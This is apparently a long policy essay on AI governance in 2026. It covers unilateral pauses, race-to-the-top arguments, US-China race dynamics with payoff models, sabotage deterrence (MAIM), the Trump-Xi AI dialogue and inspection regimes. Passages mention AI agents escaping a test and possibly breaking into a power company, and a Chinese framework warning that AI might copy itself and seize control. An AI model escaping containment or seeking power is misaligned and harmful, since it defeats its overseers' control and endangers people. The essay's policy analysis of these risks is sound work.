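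His charge is plausible because rules often cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on audits, and one with $200 million would spend 25%. Anthropic would also have an advantage if the law required tests it already ran.

Some of Amodei's other requests fit Sacks's charge less well. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would also spare most start-ups. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail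 to reduce risk.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei shouldn't decide how the industry regulates itself, because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom, but he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is particularly sceptical about evaluators who work inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can punish them. An AI evaluator may earn a fraction of what the company's own staff earn and may hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

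METR's study gives him some support. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But it took no payment from Anthropic, disclosed these problems itself and concluded publicly that the company's August report understated the acceleration. The evaluators were independent enough to embarrass Anthropic, but they could not make it publish the evidence or slow down.

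### Could one company simply stop?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers Anthropic's restraint absurdly small. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If people were to lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would delay the disaster by at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, but Anthropic hasn't offered to adopt the longer waits on its own. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

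This position is called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it. Amodei rejects stopping but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A single company can clearly pause, since OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks. It is less clear how much a longer pause would delay everyone else. If Anthropic led by three months and stopped, its closest competitor would reach the same point about three months later and then take the lead. The delay could be longer if other companies learn from Anthropic's work, as Anthropic's redactions imply they do. The largest effect might come from the shock of a leading company stopping its most valuable research, which could persuade governments to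 act or rivals to negotiate. Anthropic's researchers could also just move to OpenAI. No leading developer has tried such a pause, so there is little evidence either way.

The need for a pause depends on how soon the loop could escape human control. Some researchers see little danger. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, describes recursive self-improvement as a "hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern in steady progress that may or may not speed up. METR's study has since made the speed-up harder to dismiss, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether faster progress will lead to loss of control.

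### Does a race to the top work?

Amodei's "race to the top" argument relies heavily on recruitment. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He thinks this works best for the leading company.

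Mowshowitz likes the recruitment idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which could give its competitors a false impression of what matters to recruits.

It would help to confirm the argument if a competitor copied a burdensome safety practice soon after Anthropic introduced it and before any law required it. The competitor's private messages would also have to show that it was worried about losing staff or customers, and it would have to keep the practice when doing so became inconvenient. Even then, the benefit would have to outweigh the extra speed that Anthropic's success added to the race, which is much harder to measure.

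The record so far is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but all three companies have since revised their rules to take competitors' conduct into account. Altman endorsed outside evaluators after Amodei did, and the White House accord includes them. But the president had summoned the companies to sign it, so the accord offers little evidence of whether market forces would have been enough. In August, OpenAI made the bigger sacrifice of pausing some training, and Anthropic declined to do the same.

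The 14-day wait is a cleaner test of Amodei's argument because it is specific, Anthropic gives something up by waiting, and no law requires it. If OpenAI or Google adopted a similar rule and let outsiders check it, his argument would look much stronger. If they instead use the two weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have more reason to abandon the wait.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic began selling its shares to the public in November, between METR's assessment and Amodei's second essay. Karpf had said in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic needs to grow very quickly to justify that valuation, and a long pause would make such growth difficult.

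A stock market listing can also make a company more open. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks, which gives Anthropic a legal reason to disclose risks that its publicity might leave out. The public learned from a document written for the share sale that the company had met its threshold for automated research.

Altman said OpenAI would put off its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors also expect growth, so OpenAI still faces pressure to compete, even without a daily share price. Staying private also leaves OpenAI with fewer legal duties to tell the public what it knows.

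Investors reacted calmly to Anthropic's six-week delay, but a delay long enough for a competitor to take some of its largest customers would be a better test of what its new shareholders will accept.

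## The United States, China and the race to superintelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. It wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. The Commission can't make policy, and private companies still do most AI development, but the Trump administration took up the language of a race. Rendall and colleagues quote the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 the president compared the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project.

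None of this commits the United States to building superintelligence first. A country can compete over chips, customers and military software without pursuing it. Katzke and Futerman wrote in late 2024 that most of American politics favoured only a general technological lead. The arguments for and against a national race concern superintelligence, which is a narrower and more dangerous goal.

### The case for racing at full strength

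Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps matched only by that of nuclear weapons. He thought the owner could invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them and might find a way to disable an enemy's nuclear missiles. That October, Amodei similarly urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

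Advocates of racing also fear what the Chinese government would do with such power. A dictatorship with superintelligent systems could watch every citizen and might no longer need the loyalty of soldiers or officials, so it might never fall. People who believe this think a safe Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. In the race models, this belief corresponds to an enmity close to 1, which makes very large risks acceptable.

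They also don't think restraint is safe, because the United States couldn't be sure that China had stopped too. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an AI Manhattan Project but share this doubt. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a moratorium, such as hacking, and that without inspections each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the United States safer, because it could spend part of the lead on safety and still reach superintelligence first. He hoped the United States could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime.

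Katzke and Futerman use invented figures to show why a government might race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. In their example, American officials see a 10% risk of losing control if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States, outcomes they consider equally bad. They therefore build it. But if an agreement with China cut the 20% risk to 5%, holding back would be safer.

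### How the premises could defeat the race

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. They then argue that a race would defeat its own purpose:

1. The advantage has to arrive suddenly. If AI increased military power gradually, China could keep up or intervene before the gap became decisive. The advantage also has to cancel China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, since otherwise China could still deter the United States.
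2. China would then regard the American project as a threat to its survival, and could steal the results or attack the data centres. Better American security would make theft harder and an attack more tempting.
3. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the contest would be close, leaving the United States no lead to spend on safety.
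4. If the United States avoided a war, it would still face a high risk of losing control. Sudden progress leaves little time to test each system, and nobody could recover control of a machine that can defeat every army.
5. If Americans did keep control, a few officials or executives would command a force that Congress, the courts and the army could not resist. A race to protect democracy might end it at home.

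They conclude that both governments would prefer joint restraint, so the contest is a trust dilemma. These are the payoffs they use to illustrate it:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If *q* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is one ninth, so the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that China will. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could be enough.

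The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is 2 in the table. If it were 9, the United States would need to be at least 50% confident in China's restraint. If it were 15, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates and critics of racing disagree mainly about this number. Advocates think the United States could win without a war, keep control of its AI and use its power well. Katzke and Futerman doubt all three claims, so they think even the winner would wish that nobody had raced.

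Their reply works well against anyone who expects a sudden and decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but gradual one, although that person also has less reason to risk disaster to get it. The reply also assumes that governments are well informed and put survival first. A leader who wants to dominate other countries, or who thinks that losing control of AI is science fiction, would value winning alone much more.

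### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, also oppose a race, but they are less sure that superintelligence would be decisive. They first argue that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and an American campaign to beat China might provoke a competitor that would otherwise have moved more slowly.

They also think a race would make war more likely. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker country might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, a decision the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated. Governments can't count an enemy's AI abilities the way they can count its missiles, so two of them might go to war, each believing it would win. And many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

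Katzke and Futerman expect a threatened rival to consider attacking first. Rendall and his colleagues give reasons to doubt this: officials may not take superintelligence seriously until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over computer research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in power. Rapid, visible progress in a rival's AI could create similar fears. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, but a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack first.

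The third danger they describe is loss of control. They question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to improve safety, because it works only if the leading government wants to use its lead that way. They argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. The White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence to the contrary, since it includes outside evaluators, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

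One proposal is for rival countries to share AI safety research, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research is harder because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

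### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In early 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. Bank of America estimated that China would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI in 2025. In the United States, Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together invested more than $300 billion that year, much of it in AI.

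Spending totals don't show what the money is for, but official Chinese plans concentrate on putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably focus more on gathering the best chips in a few laboratories. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

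Chinese officials have also begun to prepare for losing control of AI. A government-backed safety framework warned in September 2024 that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from people. In 2025 a national emergency plan listed AI among the dangers to monitor, and President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't show that Chinese developers take strong precautions. A government might also prepare for accidents because it expects its companies to build dangerous systems.

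Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public statements suggesting such a race. They quote AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States were almost entirely responsible for creating and spreading the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

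There is evidence against this view. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder has long said he wants to build artificial general intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, a small sign of the secrecy Rendall and his colleagues looked for. They mention the contrary evidence only in a footnote. Most of their sources on Chinese intentions also date from 2025 or spring 2026, before the rapid progress and accidents of summer 2026.

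The lack of a public Chinese plan is weak evidence that no plan exists, because governments can hide large programmes. The Soviet Union hid dozens of germ weapons sites for two decades. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide if it needed enormous data centres. On the public evidence, Chinese companies are competing hard to build the best models, but there is little sign that the state is directing them in a race to superintelligence.

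American companies might well be moving just as fast if China had no AI industry. The founders of OpenAI set out to beat Google, and OpenAI's nearest rival in 2026 was Anthropic. Competition with China may matter more to the American government, which decides whether to restrain those companies.

### How a false belief can start a race

In a security dilemma, a state that tries to make itself safer makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. This can happen even if both states would rather hold back.

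Suppose winning alone is worth 9 in the table above, so that each country needs 50% confidence that the other will hold back before it will do so itself. China would in fact hold back, but American officials put the chance of that at only 40%, so they start a crash programme. China was 70% confident that the United States would hold back, but its confidence falls to 10% when it sees the new data centres, and it starts its own programme. This looks to the Americans like proof that they were right. A historian who saw only the two programmes could not easily tell that a mistake had started them.

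Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. American officials say the restrictions are meant to protect national security. Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to hold back China's economy, and the restrictions give them a strong reason to develop their own chips. But the United States has repeatedly relaxed the restrictions, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and his co-authors take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

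Rendall and his colleagues also ask who benefits from the belief in a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would like fewer rules and more public support. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and his colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with special information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, as Soviet military intelligence did to win money for new weapons. The companies may still be right, so their claims need checking against what China is doing.

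### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will stop one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

They argue that a country that is behind has a reason to stop the leader's project before it succeeds, because the leader could either lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and be able to dominate everybody else. The trailing country could begin with spying and then have hackers or insiders quietly corrupt the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten targets unconnected with AI.

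The leader would struggle to protect itself. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and his colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. They believe states already face this situation, whether or not they have noticed. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

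In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of MAIM. They stress that MAIM relies on attacking early, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They dismiss the objection that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, arguing that a developer who expects to fail has less reason to try, whoever causes the failure.

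Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that such a threat would deter anyone, because a government loses its project whether it obeys or is attacked for disobeying. In an example with invented numbers, superintelligence is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20. Even with a 70% chance of sabotage, the attempt has an expected value of 30 − 20 = 10, so a government would go ahead. Sabotage would deter it only if the chance rose above 80%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even when it fails to stop the project, because the developer has to spend money on defences instead of research and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

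Detection is another difficulty. A rival might attack too early because of poor intelligence, or too late because of an unexpected breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on AI projects, that security at most AI companies is weak, and that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. The last point is true, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more reliable.

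Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the trigger. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anybody to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest it would take months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how devastating it would have to be, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

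The events of 2026 make the proposed trigger look less clear. AI did a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI under human direction, and no single month stands out as the one when China should have acted. Delaney warns that the United States could advance in small steps without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene. An ambiguous threat may discourage a reckless leap but do little to prevent steady progress.

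Hendrycks and Khoja answer fears of escalation by arguing that a country would start with small attacks, each showing how seriously it took the threat. They also argue that superintelligence itself creates the tension, and that agreed steps and inspections would make it less dangerous. But the victim might not see a small attack as a limited warning. An AI project's computers may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so an attempt to slow the project could look like the start of a war.

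Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives odds for each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, but they show that sabotage might be common without being stabilising.

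MAIM also combines the two dangers of strategic competition, because a government would deliberately do harm to prevent a reckless decision about AI. Its supporters regard this as self-defence, and an attack on an empty computer hall might injure nobody. But Delaney's list of possible attacks includes secretly hiring criminals to blow up data centres and repeatedly assassinating leading AI researchers. Killing civilian scientists to change another country's policy would fit the usual meaning of terrorism, even if the state behind it believed it was saving the world. Attacks by hired criminals would also be deniable, like the attacks that Pakistan's rivals accuse it of sponsoring.

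Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest protection against hackers, so that rival states could monitor and disrupt their work. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want companies to keep their model weights away from terrorists. Companies might be able to do both, since state hackers are far more skilled than most terrorists, but others could also exploit a weakness left open for a foreign government.

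### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Trump and Xi then agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

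The two governments described the agreement in nearly identical terms but gave it different names. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two countries have agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

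Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects a government's decisions about safety, but a president who dislikes regulation, or whose supporters would lose money from it, might publicly give the same reason.

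On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting, planned around a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither public statements nor officials had made clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

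A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials who found them might assume that the American government had attacked. With a quick call, American officials could explain the accident and help engineers stop it. But China would have to believe them, and the American government would have to know about the accident and be willing to admit it. Admitting it would reveal what American companies' models can do and how badly the companies had guarded them. Soviet officials faced a similar choice after anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, and they lied for 13 years. Regular contact before an emergency might make it easier for one government to admit an accident and for the other to believe it, though it wouldn't by itself slow AI development in either country.

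### What inspectors would have to show

An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would need far more information than a hotline provides. Inspectors would have to answer at least four questions:

- Where are the advanced chips?
- Are those chips training new models, running experiments or serving customers?
- How much of the research are AI systems doing without human direction?
- Is anybody working at a site that the government has not declared?

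Technology could help track AI chips. Satellites can spot large data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering could show whether declared chips stay in place. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that a chip could calculate its position from the time signals take to reach it. The result would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is often enough to identify which country the chip is in.

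Checking what the chips are doing without exposing secrets is much harder. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. An inspector who checks that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might also learn how the army uses AI. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the project complied. They call this idea speculative, and each government would have to trust an inspector that the other might have tampered with.

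Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, find that arms control works best when outsiders can easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology has not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That seemed more plausible in 2024 than it does now. Leading companies develop their most advanced models while selling similar ones to the public. They can also move work quickly between projects, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra in August 2026. An inspector who watched only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though OpenAI's work as a whole had hardly slowed.

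Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. If winning alone is worth 15 and joint restraint is worth 10, each country would like to cheat. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to respond, in which case both countries race and get 1 each. The expected value of cheating is 15 × (1 − *d*) + *d*, which is less than 10 once *d* exceeds about 36%. If winning alone were worth 100, *d* would have to exceed 91%. Inspections might therefore work even if advocates of racing are right that each side wants to win, unless the prize is so large that even a small chance of getting away with cheating is worth taking.

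Inspectors would need to detect violations early enough for others to act. If the last stage of development took a year, inspectors who visited every three months could raise the alarm in time. If it took three weeks, they would probably arrive too late, and an agreement would have to set its limits well before that stage. Detection would also become harder over time. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan depends on superintelligence needing very large data centres, and Rendall and his colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware.
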